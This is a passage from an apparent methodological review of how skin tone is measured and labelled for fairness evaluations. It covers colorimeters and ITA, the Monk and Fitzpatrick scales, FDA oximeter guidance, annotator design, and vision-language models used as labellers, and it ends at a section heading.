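The ITA classes are much narrower for light skin than for dark, which reflects their history. According to Weir and colleagues, the system began with more than 35,000 measurements, all from people of European ancestry, and had four classes from "very light" to "tan". Other researchers added the darker classes later. Lipnick and colleagues consider the usual cut-offs for dark skin too light. In their sample, 14% had an ITA below −30° but only 7% were below −50°, so a study could fill its "dark" group with few people who have very dark skin. An evaluator can avoid this problem by keeping ITA as a continuous number, as Weir and colleagues did.

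Colorimeters give very repeatable readings. When Weir and colleagues measured each patch three times, the intraclass correlation was 0.98. But a repeatable instrument can still be wrong by a constant amount, and two instruments can give different readings for the same skin. *Seeing Skin Tone Differently* (Sooriyaarachchi, Proulx and colleagues, 2026) measured the foreheads of 52 people with two commercial devices, the Delfin SkinColorCatch and the Nix Spectro 2. Repeated readings from the same device agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.989 for the Delfin and 0.966 for the Nix, but the Nix readings were on average 35.7 degrees lower, more than enough to change "light" to "tan" or "brown". One participant who reported the lightest Fitzpatrick type got a Nix reading of −32°, which counts as dark.

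The two devices ranked people in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.91, so an evaluator who wants to know whether errors increase as skin gets darker could use either. But the number of people below a fixed cut-off depends on the device. Two of the 52 people fell below −50° on the Delfin, and nine did on the Nix. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues had only one unit of each device, so they could not tell how much of the gap was due to the device model rather than the particular unit. Their results are a good reason to name the instrument next to any ITA value, and to pool readings from different instruments only if some people have been measured with both.

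An instrument also costs money and needs the person to be present. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues give prices of around $1,500 for the Nix, $8,500 for the Delfin and $10,000 for a laboratory-grade spectrophotometer, which measures reflected light wavelength by wavelength. The operator has to hold the device lightly against the skin, because pressure drives blood out and changes the skin's colour.

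### ITA from images

Because ITA is a formula, anyone can apply it to the pixels of an existing picture, and many researchers do. Alipour, Burke and Courtney (2026), in *Limitations of ITA for Skin Type Estimation Under Uncontrolled Imaging Conditions*, reviewed methods for measuring skin type and found that ITA was the most common and that researchers usually applied it without accounting for lighting.

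Weir and colleagues photographed their patients' lesion-free skin through dermatoscopes, computed ITA from the median colour of each image and compared it with the colorimeter measurement. The two agreed poorly, with an intraclass correlation between 0.00 and 0.19 depending on the lighting mode. This was despite more consistent light than in an ordinary photograph, since a dermatoscope is a magnifier with a built-in lamp, held on or just above the skin. The researchers attributed the poor agreement to differences between polarised and ordinary light and to the way each camera processes colour. If a fairness test groups dermoscopic images by ITA computed this way, the groups may bear little relation to the patients' skin.

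Alipour and colleagues used fixed cut-offs to convert ITA into Fitzpatrick types for 920 patches of healthy skin in ordinary clinical photographs. The converted types matched the dermatologist's labels for 22.9% of patches, whereas labelling every patch "type II" would have matched 51.3%. Uneven lighting explains some of the mismatch, but Fitzpatrick types also depend on how skin burns, which even a perfect measurement of colour does not capture.

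Ulrich, Zink and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fitzpatrick*, used more standardised pictures, from whole-body scans of 214 patients, and converted ITA into both scales. Their program matched the Monk label for 89% of faces and 92% of arms, but matched the Fitzpatrick label for only 20% of faces and 0.5% of arms (about one of the 214 patients). Random guessing would do far better on arms, so the program's Fitzpatrick cut-offs must have been badly placed for these images, and the comparison exaggerates the Monk scale's advantage. The Monk figures also overstate the program's accuracy across shades, because most patients belonged to a few common ones. When the researchers averaged the accuracy for each shade, the result was only 66–68%.

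A better approach is to train a neural network on images paired with colorimeter readings, so that it learns how colour in the image relates to skin colour. Benčević, Romić and colleagues (2026) did this in *Colorimeter-Supervised Skin Tone Estimation from Dermatoscopic Images for Fairness Auditing*, using the data from the 64 New York patients. They always tested the network on patients whose data had not been used to train it. Its ITA estimates had an intraclass correlation of 0.94 with the colorimeter, compared with 0.44 and 0.58 for two methods that pick out representative skin pixels and average them.

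Individual estimates are still rough. About 95% fell between 22 degrees below and 23 degrees above the colorimeter's reading, so the network could classify a person with light skin as "tan". The correlation is high partly because Weir and colleagues chose patients who covered the whole range of skin types. Errors of the same size would give an intraclass correlation of only about 0.7 in a collection where ITA had a standard deviation of 12 degrees, and many dermoscopic collections probably have a similar spread. When Benčević and colleagues ran the network on two widely used collections, most estimates lay between 0 and 50 degrees. A second network, which predicts Fitzpatrick type, put fewer than 1% of the images in types V and VI.

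Before evaluators can rely on such networks, someone needs to test them in other clinics and with other cameras. The training readings all came from one hospital, two types of camera and normal skin, whereas diagnostic collections consist of pictures of lesions, some of them cancerous. Benčević and colleagues suggest cutting the lesion out of the picture first, but they had no colorimeter readings to check whether this works.

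### Does a clearer disparity mean a better scale?

Weir and colleagues also compared the scales by using them in a disaggregated evaluation. They ran a melanoma classifier on 587 images of skin lesions. The classifier, which won a public competition in 2020, gives each image a risk score from 0% to 100%. A dermatologist had just examined the patients, and any suspicious lesions had already gone for biopsy, so the researchers assumed that the remaining lesions were harmless and that a good classifier would give them low scores.

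Scores were similar across most Monk shades but higher for shades 8 and 9. Across Fitzpatrick types, only type VI stood out. Weir and colleagues compared groups using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the shares of two groups that fall at or below the same score. The statistic grew faster with the distance between Monk shades than between Fitzpatrick types. They concluded that the Monk scale may be better at revealing unequal performance.

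That may be true, but a larger difference is weak evidence for it, because small groups produce large gaps by chance. The dark Monk groups were small, with 27 images at shade 8 and 11 at shade 9. Even if the classifier treated all skin alike, the expected statistic would be a little under 0.3 between the 53 images at shade 1 and the 11 at shade 9, and about 0.12 between the 92 images of Fitzpatrick type I and the 99 of type VI. These figures assume that the images are independent, but the study included up to 13 lesions per patient, so the 11 images at shade 9 may come from only one or two people.

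The Monk labels can also vary within one patient. Raters chose a shade for each lesion's location, so a patient's tanned arm could be a 6 and their back a 4. If the classifier gives higher scores to lesions on sun-damaged skin, a comparison by Monk shade would show part of that effect, but a comparison by Fitzpatrick type would not.

Labels that put people in the wrong group can inflate a disparity. For example, if raters had looked at the classifier's scores and labelled the high-scoring lesions "dark", they would have produced the clearest difference of all. A fairer comparison of the scales would measure the disparity with a colorimeter and see which scale comes closest to reproducing it. Weir and colleagues could not do this because they took colorimeter readings only on skin without lesions.

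### What regulators have chosen

Regulators have had to choose a skin-tone measure for pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, usually on a finger. *A survey of skin tone assessment in prospective research* (Weir, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis in which oximeters missed low oxygen in 17% of Black patients and 6.2% of white patients.

The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), draft guidance from the US regulator of medical devices, recommends using the Monk scale and ITA together. A manufacturer would test its oximeter on at least 150 healthy adults and compare the readings with blood samples. Staff would rate each person's forehead on the Monk scale and group people into shades 1–4, 5–7 and 8–10, with at least a quarter of the participants in each group. At least half of the darkest group would also need a forehead ITA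 of −50° or lower. This requirement stops a manufacturer from filling the group with people who only just qualify as shade 8.

For the results, the FDA recommends three tests:

- the root-mean-square error over all participants is below 3 percentage points;
- the average error differs between any two Monk groups by less than 1.5 points when blood oxygen is above 85%, and by less than 3.5 points when it is between 70% and 85%;
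- the average error changes by less than the same limits over a 100-degree change in ITA, measured where the sensor touches the skin.

An overall error limit would not be enough. Suppose an oximeter has random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points for everyone, and also reads 2 points too high for the quarter of participants with the darkest skin. Its root-mean-square error is 2.2 points, so it passes the first test, but it fails the second because 2 points is over the 1.5-point limit.

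The guidance is still a draft, and FDA guidance is not binding even in its final form. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported on 2 October that finalising it was among the agency's second-tier priorities for the 2027 fiscal year. The FDA's 2013 guidance applies until the draft is finalised.

The international standard for oximeters has also changed. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, a study of the devices England's health service used to monitor COVID patients at home, reports that the previous edition required observations from only ten people and had no skin-tone requirement. The study found that the edition's single overall error figure was insensitive to differences by skin tone that could matter to patients. According to Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues, the third edition, ISO 80601-2-61:2026, comes with a method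 for characterising skin tone, and manufacturers are expected to balance their participants across the world's range of skin tones.

The FDA's three Monk groups overlap heavily in measured colour. Diamantidis and colleagues measured the forearms of their 517 participants with a spectrophotometer and found that 67.1% of the 5–7 group overlapped in colour with the 1–4 group, and 63.0% overlapped with the 8–10 group. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some of the middle group's range must overlap with both neighbours. The percentages depend on how the edges of each group are defined, and the overlap may differ on the forehead, where the FDA asks for the reading. But heavy overlap is unsurprising given the spread within a single Monk shade, for which the same poster reports an average standard deviation of 11.8 degrees of ITA, compared with 13.7 within a Fitzpatrick type.

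Overlap makes a disparity harder to see, because people with the same measured colour appear on both sides of the comparison. The FDA's third test partly makes up for this by using ITA at the sensor directly, but its result then depends on the instrument. Of the 52 people Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues measured, nine had an ITA below −50° when measured with a Nix but only two when measured with a Delfin, so an oximeter manufacturer's choice of device could change how many participants it counts in that range. The draft asks manufacturers to submit their measurement protocol, which would at least let the agency see which device they used.

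### Which measure for which purpose

A colorimeter or spectrophotometer is the best choice for a sensor or model whose errors may depend on how much light the skin reflects. Either instrument measures that reflectance, and the evaluator can analyse ITA as a continuous number without choosing a cutoff for dark skin. The reading should come from the part of the body that the system uses, such as the fingertip for an oximeter. Weir, Dempsey and colleagues recommend taking three readings each time. If the budget covers only some participants, their readings are still valuable for checking everyone else's labels.

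The Monk scale suits photographs of people whom the evaluator cannot reach, and studies of discrimination by people who see the photographs, where the evaluator wants viewers' impressions of skin tone. The evidence supports using it for broad comparisons, such as shades 1–3 against 8–10, but gives little support for claims about neighbouring shades. Leaving out the middle shades reduces the overlap between the groups, although the result doesn't cover the people in between. When participants are available but an instrument is not, asking them to rate themselves on the Monk scale is cheap and, judging by the Rotterdam evidence, about as good as having an investigator rate them.

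For archives of dermoscopic images, averaging pixels and applying the ITA formula is the weakest option. A network trained on colorimeter readings is much better on the evidence so far, if the evaluator can check it against some readings from the same kind of camera. Without that check, its estimates are more useful for describing how few dark-skinned patients a collection contains than for assigning a particular patient to a group.

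Fitzpatrick type remains the right measure for sun sensitivity. Weir, Dempsey and colleagues list its proper uses as assessing how people burn and tan under ultraviolet therapy, estimating skin-cancer risk and predicting how well someone will tolerate lasers and chemical peels. An evaluation of a model that recommends ultraviolet doses should check whether the model fails more often for people who burn easily, and ITA is a poor substitute for asking people how easily they burn. The type should come from the questionnaire, because a guess from a photograph loses the information about how a person's skin reacts to sun.

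The other argument for Fitzpatrick is that years of dermatology datasets and published evaluations use it, so a team that switched to Monk shades could no longer tell whether a new model had a smaller disparity than the old one. Converting the old labels with a fixed table would not solve this, because people of one Fitzpatrick type can have very different skin colours. It is better to keep the old labels for comparisons over time and add Monk shades or instrument readings for new conclusions about skin tone.

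## Setting up the annotation task

After choosing a scale, an evaluator has to decide who will apply it, what they will look at and how they may answer. Many papers leave these details out. *Skin Deep* (Barrett, Chen and Zhang, 2023) reviewed 50 papers and found that only nine described in detail how they produced their skin-tone labels. Most experiments on annotation choices concern skin tone, but an evaluator who collects guesses about gender, race or age faces nearly all of the same choices.

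### Who annotates, and from where

Schumann and colleagues built a test set for annotators from 1,515 images of 19 people, who between them covered the whole Monk scale. The pictures of each person varied in pose and lighting, but the photographer took them all within four hours so that tanning wouldn't change anyone's skin tone. Ellis Monk, who created the scale, then labelled each person. Professional annotators without special expertise, based in India, the Philippines, Brazil, Hungary and Ghana, rated the images. Five annotators in each country rated every image, giving 25 ratings per image.

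Annotators in the same country agreed closely. With all the pictures of a person grouped together, the intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single rater was between 0.86 and 0.94, depending on the country. The median rating from all five countries was within one shade of Monk's label for 18 of the 19 people. That range covers up to three of the ten shades, however, and the median was on average 0.78 of a shade from Monk's label.

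Professional photographers did no better than the crowd. Schumann and colleagues also asked five photographers in India and five in the United States to rate one good and one badly lit portrait of most of the same people. The Indian panel's median was within one shade of Monk's label for 88.9% of portraits, and the American panel's for 83.4%. The crowd had the advantage of more raters and more pictures of each person, but the result still gives an evaluator little reason to pay for professional photographers.

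Ratings from annotators in the five countries differed systematically, both on the 19 people and on a large sample of everyday photographs. The contrast between the Indian and American photographers is weaker evidence that country matters, because the two panels differed significantly on only three of 36 portraits, and about two would be expected to differ by chance.

Which country's annotators to hire depends on what the label should represent. If it should record how hosts in the United States see their guests, annotators should come from the United States. Schumann and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis, hiring in the region where people will use the system. If no particular audience matters, they recommend a mixture of regions. Their annotators earned roughly $6 an hour in India and $19 in Hungary, so hiring by price alone would unintentionally give one country's view.

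Annotators' own appearance might also affect their ratings. Barrett and colleagues asked 165 people in the United States to rate their own skin and the skin in photographs, and found no significant link between the two. But 78% of these annotators were White and few had dark skin, so the study could easily have missed a link. The first 153 came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and were 84% White. The researchers then recruited 12 more through personal contacts to make the group more varied. Evaluators who want a mixed panel will probably have to recruit for it deliberately too.

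### How many annotators per image

Studies usually use three annotators per image, but Schumann and colleagues recommend ten, two from each of at least five regions. The Spearman-Brown formula, kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), gives the reliability of the average of k ratings when a single rating has reliability r. If r is 0.40, averaging three ratings gives a reliability of (3 × 0.40) / (1 + 2 × 0.40) = 1.2 / 1.8, or 0.67. Averaging ten raises it to 4 / 4.6, or 0.87.

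| One rater | Three raters | Five raters | Ten raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The bottom row starts from the lowest of the five countries' ICCs, and there ten raters are barely better than three. But the 19 people covered the whole scale. In a dataset where people's skin tones had a standard deviation of about one shade, the same annotators with the same scatter would have a single-rater ICC of only about 0.4. An evaluator should therefore estimate r from a pilot on the actual dataset. Turned round, the formula gives the number of raters needed to reach a target reliability R:

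k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

Reaching 0.90 takes 14 raters if r is 0.40, but only two if r is 0.86.

The formula assumes that annotators' errors are independent and so tend to cancel. Suppose a filter makes everyone in a set of portraits look one shade darker, and annotators' ratings scatter around the wrong shade with a standard deviation of one. Averaging three ratings cuts the scatter to 0.58 of a shade and averaging ten cuts it to 0.32, but both averages are still centred one shade too dark. The ICC stays the same, because adding one shade to every rating leaves the differences between people unchanged. If the filter affects only some of the portraits, the ICC may even rise, because the extra darkness seen by all the annotators is treated as a real difference between people.

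The best argument for spreading ten annotators over five regions is that annotators from one country can share a bias that people elsewhere do not have. Suppose, using invented figures, that country averages vary around the worldwide average with a standard deviation of half a shade, and individuals vary around their own country's average with a standard deviation of one shade. The average of ten annotators from one country would then miss the worldwide average by a typical 0.59 of a shade, and a hundred would still miss it by 0.51. Two annotators from each of five countries would miss it by 0.39. Recruiting more widely does not remove a bias that people in every country share, such as a tendency to read dim photographs as dark skin.

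Extra ratings are cheap compared with asking people about themselves. Schumann and colleagues spent about $780,000 on crowd ratings of their own images and of 86,809 faces from Open Images, a public photo collection. At 25 ratings each, that is roughly 35 cents a rating, or $3.50 for ten ratings of one face. An evaluator with less money can collect fewer ratings for well-lit pictures, where Schumann and colleagues think one annotator from each of five regions is probably enough, and save the full ten for badly lit ones.

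### What the annotators see

A close crop of a face hides the light source, so Schumann and colleagues showed annotators a thumbnail of the person beside the full photograph. They also mixed the test images into a much larger set so that annotators would be less likely to recognise a face and repeat an earlier answer instead of judging the new picture.

Matias and colleagues showed annotators several photographs of the same person together because they wanted one label for each person. This works for labelling someone's usual skin tone, since annotators can discount a picture taken in bright sun. It would be wrong for a study of how people react to a particular picture, where annotators should see only what the audience sees. In either case, annotators should not see the output of the model under test, because knowing that it failed could influence the label.

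Deciding whether to show annotators faces is harder. Barrett and colleagues randomly assigned their 165 annotators to eight conditions, which combined two types of image, two scales and two directions for the scale. Some saw portraits, and others saw close-ups of skin conditions with no face or only part of one. Each annotator rated six images by marking a lower and an upper limit on a continuous bar. The researchers measured agreement by how much these limits varied between annotators, and each annotator's uncertainty by the distance between their two limits. Annotators agreed significantly more on the portraits.

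A face might help people see colour because it has a large area of skin at different angles to the light, which gives clues about the lighting. *TrueSkin* (Lu, 2025) describes a portrait under strong red light in which most of the skin looks red, but a small shaded area in the middle of the face shows that the person is pale. A close-up of a rash gives fewer such clues.

Annotators may instead infer the person's race from the face and then choose the shade they expect. This would also raise agreement, because people in one country tend to share these expectations. Barrett and colleagues mention earlier researchers who thought human annotators were more consistent than software for this reason. Choosing shades this way would be a serious fault in an evaluation, because a disparity "by skin tone" would then partly be a disparity by perceived race.

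The experiment cannot separate these explanations. The portraits and the close-ups came from different collections and showed different people, and the close-ups showed diseased skin, which some annotators found upsetting. Barrett and colleagues also had no independent measure of the correct shade. A better test would use photographs of people whose skin had been measured with a colorimeter. Half of the annotators would see the whole picture, and the other half would see the same picture with the facial features covered. If faces help people see colour, the labels from annotators who saw the whole picture should be closer to the colorimeter readings. If annotators are inferring race, people with the same reading but different apparent races should get different shades, and the gap should shrink when the features are covered.

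Matias and colleagues tried to prevent the problem with a ten-page protocol that forbade annotators from inferring skin tone from race. The rule is worth having, but people may make the inference without noticing. Covering the features, or asking about a bare arm where one is visible, does not depend on annotators' self-control.

### How the scale is shown, and what training annotators get

Barrett and colleagues found that the choice between the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales had no significant effect on agreement. This is weak evidence that the scales are interchangeable, because annotators marked a range on a continuous bar with one scale's colour swatches underneath and never had to choose between six categories or ten. With separate categories, a finer scale gives people more chances to disagree. Lu first tried to label images with scales of 10 and 36 shades, but fewer than 30% of the images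 reached a valid consensus, so the final dataset has six categories.

Annotators were generally surer of their answers, marking narrower ranges, when the bar ran from dark to light, although this did not happen with Fitzpatrick swatches and close-ups of skin. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar order may have made people take more care. They also point out that the tool asked for the lower limit first, and that the annotators, who were mostly light-skinned, may have found it easier to place this limit at the dark end. If the second explanation is right, the effect may disappear when annotators click on a swatch instead of marking a range. A narrower range is not necessarily more accurate, so the result does not show which order is better. An evaluator can give each order to half of the annotators, which also shows whether the order affects the labels.

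Training can consist of worked examples, written rules or practice with feedback. Barrett and colleagues had everyone complete a tutorial that responded to their answers. Matias and colleagues kept reference photographs on the screen throughout, including examples in low light and with partly covered faces. Schumann and colleagues released their 1,515 images so that others could train annotators with them, and recommend that training images show people from the whole scale in varied lighting. Their trained annotators came as close to Monk's labels on badly lit images as on well-lit ones, but they did not test an untrained group, so it is unclear how much the training helped.

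Annotators can also have too much training. If the label is meant to record an ordinary viewer's first impression, an annotator who has learned to correct for lighting no longer judges as an ordinary viewer would. An evaluator studying first impressions should explain how to use the annotation tool without teaching annotators which answer is right.

### Letting annotators answer "cannot tell"

Some images don't show enough for an annotator to judge a person's group. The person may be facing away, wearing gloves and a hood, or only a few pixels high. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* discarded person bounding boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because below that size automatic labels of perceived gender no longer reliably matched human ones. It also allowed the answers "unclear" and, for boxes that contained several people, "mixed". Without such options, an annotator has to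 guess, and the guess looks like any other label in the finished dataset.

Dropping every picture that annotators cannot label can distort the measured disparity, because pictures that are hard for annotators are often hard for the model too. Suppose a face detector misses 10% of faces in clear pictures and 40% in dim ones, whichever group the person belongs to. Group A has 80 clear pictures and 20 dim ones, and group B has 50 of each. The detector misses 16% of group A and 25% of group B, a disparity of 9 percentage points. If annotators answer "cannot tell" for every dim picture and the evaluator drops those pictures, the detector misses 10% of each group and the measured disparity falls to zero.

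Keeping only images on which annotators agree has the same drawback. Lu kept an image only if at least four of six annotators chose the same category, which makes the labels more consistent but may leave out many of the difficult images. Using the median rating keeps those images in the evaluation.

Schumann and colleagues let annotators skip a picture that showed no skin, and flag a picture as difficult when skin was visible but hard to judge. An evaluator who collects a best guess along with such a flag can compute the disparity with and without the flagged cases. The evaluator should at least count the skipped pictures and report the model's error rate on them, which shows whether they were unusually hard.

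### Models as annotators

A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, can label far more pictures than people can. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* covers nearly 200 million boxes around people. Three vision-language models first labelled a sample, and the researchers kept mainly the cases on which all three agreed. They used these cases to train a classifier, which then labelled the full set. The classifier's accuracy on held-out cases, measured as agreement with the three models, was 97.2% for perceived gender and 87.4% for perceived race.

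Comparing the classifier with people is more informative. Two human annotators labelled 648 of the images, and the average kappa between the classifier and a person was 0.638, compared with 0.654 between the two people. The classifier and the annotators also mostly confused the same groups, such as East Asian and Southeast Asian. The classifier could therefore replace one annotator about as well as another person could. But it is still only one annotator, so any peculiarity in its judgement affects all 200 million labels. For example, it sometimes assigned a gender from clothing when most of the person was hidden.

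A model that labels one attribute well may label another poorly. When *BiasIG* compared several models with its ten human annotators, MiniCPM-V-2 matched them on sex for 98.2% of images, on race for 88.5% and on age for only 32.4%. The next version, MiniCPM-V-2.5, rose to 61.5% on age but fell to 78.9% on race. An evaluator who switches to a newer model therefore has to repeat the check for every attribute.

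Skin tone seems to be difficult for models. In *Skin color representation in orthopedic literature*, Goyal, Adio and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) assign Fitzpatrick types to photographs in surgical journals. They rewrote the instructions after a pilot in which the model favoured the middle types and mistook warm surgical lighting for darker skin. A person reviewed the cases where the model reported low confidence. On 129 images, GPT-4o matched a dermatologist's rating 45.7% of the time and came within one type 90.7% of the time. Its ratings were on average 0.39 of a type too dark.

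Goyal and colleagues merged the six types into light, medium and dark. The model matched the dermatologist on 67.4% of the images, with a kappa of 0.22. Since the dermatologist rated about 81% of the images as light, answering "light" every time would have matched more often. The dermatologist rated only about four images as dark, far too few to estimate how well the model recognises dark skin. The dermatologist also judged from photographs, so the reference label is an expert's guess.

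When Goyal and colleagues reran GPT-4o on 200 images with the same instructions, it gave the same Fitzpatrick type as before 69.4% of the time. Averaging several runs would reduce this variation, but it would not correct the model's general tendency to rate skin too dark.

Lu found a bias in the opposite direction. Five openly available models matched the human consensus on 40% to 49% of images, and when they were wrong, they tended to choose a lighter skin tone. About three-quarters of the images were synthetic, so the models' accuracy on real photographs may differ. Some of the models' one-word answers were racial terms, and Lu counted "Caucasian" as "light". Models, like people, may therefore infer skin tone partly from apparent race. Because the bias differs between models and datasets, an evaluator cannot apply a standard correction and has to measure the bias on a sample of the images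 being labelled.

Rough labels may still reveal a large difference between groups. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) used vision-language models to score how image editors altered people's portraits, including their skin tone. Thirty crowdworkers then scored 1,000 of the edited images, with three people scoring each image. The models scored the editors higher than people did on carrying out the requested edit, but both sets of scores showed the same main racial disparity in how much skin tone changed. The models scored the edits rather than assigning people to groups, and the agreement was between averages, so the result isn't evidence that a model can reliably assign an individual to a group.

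### When models make the same mistakes

Letting several models vote helps less than it appears to. The five models in Lu's test made similar errors, so a majority vote would repeat many of them. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this effect for language models that judged which of two written answers was better. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their effective number is

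n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges whose errors had an average correlation (ρ) of 0.21 were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Adding more judges cannot raise the effective number above 1/ρ, which is a little under five here. Three leading models from different companies were more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in 71 models answering multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and for more accurate models. Both studies used text, so their figures do not carry over to labels for photographs, but there is no obvious reason to expect image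 models to make independent errors.

Labelling errors distort the evaluation more when the model under test makes the same errors as the labelling model. If both mistake long-haired men for women, the evaluation counts the tested model's misgendering as correct, as it would if a human annotator had made that mistake. Kim and colleagues found this effect in their text data, where using one model's answers as the answer key overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same company or model family.

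A labelling model can also exaggerate a disparity if it shares weaknesses with the model being tested. For example, dim lighting may affect both a labelling model and a face detector, as it affects both the skin-tone label and the signal in the pulse app, so that many of the missed faces are labelled "dark skin". This is an outcome-related label error, a labelling mistake that is more or less likely on the cases where the tested model errs. A pipeline that has to find a face before labelling it can instead understate a disparity. As Schumann and colleagues warn, it may miss more people in some groups than in others, and the people it misses get no label. If the detector under test misses the same people, the evaluation leaves out its worst failures.

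Using a labelling model from another company is sensible but may not be enough. Hossain and colleagues found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from one company. A direct check is to have people label two random samples, one of cases the tested model got right and one of cases it got wrong, each with enough cases from the smallest group. If the labelling model disagrees with people more often in one sample than the other, its mistakes are probably related to the tested model's mistakes.

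## Checking whether annotators agree and whether they are right

Human annotators can share a mistake as easily as labelling models can, and a shared mistake may raise their measured agreement. Suppose the true skin tones in a sample have a variance of 2, in squared shades, and each annotator's ratings scatter around the true shade with a variance of 1. The single-rater intraclass correlation (ICC) is 2 / (2 + 1), or 0.67. Now suppose every annotator also sees the same half of the people, light and dark alike, as one shade too dark, and the other half as one shade too light. The variance between people rises to 3 and the ICC to 3 / (3 + 1), or 0.75, although the labels are less accurate.

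An evaluator can therefore use annotator agreement to show that labels are unreliable, but needs reference labels to show that they are right.

### A bias that 1,523 raters shared

Cook, Howard and colleagues (2024), in *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, had evidence on both agreement and accuracy. They showed 1,523 people photographs of eight faces whose skin they had measured with a colorimeter. Four subjects identified as Black and four as White, and each group included lighter and darker people. Each rater saw one photograph of every subject, from one of three cameras, and picked the best match among ten colours. About half of the raters used the Monk scale. The others used a new scale with even steps of lightness, which the researchers had derived from measurements of 2,517 faces.

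The raters agreed well, with an ICC of 0.81 to 0.89 on the Monk scale and 0.90 to 0.92 on the new calibrated scale, depending on the camera. But when a statistical model held measured skin colour constant, their ratings of Black subjects were 2.1 shades darker than their ratings of White subjects on the Monk scale and 2.2 shades darker on the calibrated scale. This was true of Asian, Black, Hispanic and White raters. The lightness of the pixels showed no such difference, so the photographs did not cause it.

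A bias of two shades is large compared with the real differences in skin tone. Howard and colleagues' earlier colorimeter study found a gap of 13 lightness points between the average Black and the average White participant. In Cook and colleagues' model, 13 points correspond to about 1.5 Monk shades. With another 2.1 shades for race, these raters would place the two average people 3.6 shades apart. In the experiment, every picture of a White subject had an average rating lighter than about shade 5, and every picture of a Black subject had a darker one. An evaluator who divided the set there into "lighter" and "darker" skin would have divided it exactly by race.

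However, the evidence comes from only eight people. The model estimated the effects of lightness, hue, colour strength, gender and race from their faces, so one or two unusual faces could change the result considerably. The paper's confidence intervals are narrow because there were many raters, but adding raters cannot show how people would rate other faces. The direction of the bias is more credible than its exact size, because earlier experiments that Cook and colleagues cite found that perceived race affects how light people judge even greyscale faces to be.

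The experiment also does not establish the cause, because raters always saw the whole face. They may have inferred skin tone from race or reacted to another facial feature, such as lip colour, which is known to change how light the surrounding skin looks.

Recruiting more annotators would not have helped. About 250 people of varied backgrounds rated each picture on each scale, far more than the ten annotators from five regions that Schumann and colleagues recommend. The raters' race had a much smaller effect than the subject's, with White raters choosing colours about a third of a shade darker than Black raters did.

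The camera affected people's skin tone ratings much less than it affected pixel measurements. Faces from one camera measured about 23 lightness points darker than faces from another, but people's ratings changed by the equivalent of only 5 or 6 points. Human labels may therefore be better than pixel measurements when lighting varies, but they may be worse when the evaluator needs to separate skin tone from race.

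The annotation tool can also introduce a bias that all annotators share. In a companion study, people rated their own skin using the Monk colours. Those who saw the colours on a white background chose ones 0.7 of a shade lighter than those who saw them on grey. On the calibrated scale, the difference was 1.1 shades. If every annotator uses the same white page, no agreement statistic will reveal the bias.

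The two-shade difference is a serious error in a test of an optical sensor, but in a study of discrimination by people looking at photographs, it may be part of the perception the evaluator wants to record.

### Why three annotators in a hospital study agreed so poorly

Cu, Dundas and colleagues (2025) report much lower agreement in *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*. They filmed 90 surgical patients at a veterans' hospital in San Francisco and cropped the pictures to the forehead and each cheek. Three annotators rated every crop three times on the Fitzpatrick scale and three times on the Monk scale.

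| What the statistic compares | Fitzpatrick | Monk |
|---|---|---|
| Each annotator's ratings of the same patient (Cronbach's alpha) | 0.88–0.92 | 0.88–0.93 |
| The order in which annotators rank the patients (Kendall's W) | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| The average of three annotators (ICC) | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Single annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Two annotators at a time (weighted kappa) | 0.29–0.63 | 0.30–0.64 |

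Krippendorff's alpha is a relative of kappa that copes with any number of annotators and with missing ratings. It looks much worse than the ICC here mainly because the ICC describes the average of three annotators. Turning the Spearman-Brown formula round gives the ICC for one annotator:

r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

With R = 0.64 and k = 3, this gives 0.64 / 1.72, or 0.37. The Fitzpatrick figure becomes 0.39, and both are close to the alpha of 0.41.

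The single-rater figure is also the one to compare with the 0.86 to 0.94 that Schumann and colleagues found for trained annotators, which makes the gap even larger. Part of the gap arises because the hospital patients varied less in skin tone. Schumann and colleagues' subjects covered the whole Monk scale, whereas about half of the patients were White and only 10% were Black. Suppose annotators have a single-rater ICC of 0.90 for people spread evenly over ten shades. With the same scatter in their ratings, their ICC would fall to 0.37 only if the sample's skin tones had a standard deviation of about 0.7 of a shade. The hospital sample was probably more varied than that, so lack of variety is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

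Another part seems to come from one annotator. Annotators 1 and 2 had a weighted kappa of 0.63 or 0.64 with each other, but annotator 3 had only 0.29 to 0.39 with either of them. Yet all three ranked the patients in much the same order, which suggests that annotator 3 consistently rated them lighter or darker than the others did. Kendall's W ignores a constant difference like this, but the ICC that Cu and colleagues chose counts it as disagreement. The difference also helps explain the very wide confidence interval for the Monk ICC, from 0.02 to 0.85, since three people are too few to show how much annotators in general differ in this way.

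The hospital annotators also worked on their own uncalibrated screens. They saw only a crop of a cheek, which gives few clues about the lighting, and the lighting varied between wards. Schumann and colleagues' annotators saw the whole photograph. The hospital figures are a good reason for caution when rating small patches of skin under uncontrolled light, but they are weak evidence that skin-tone scales fail everywhere.

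### When noise in self-reports looks like annotator bias

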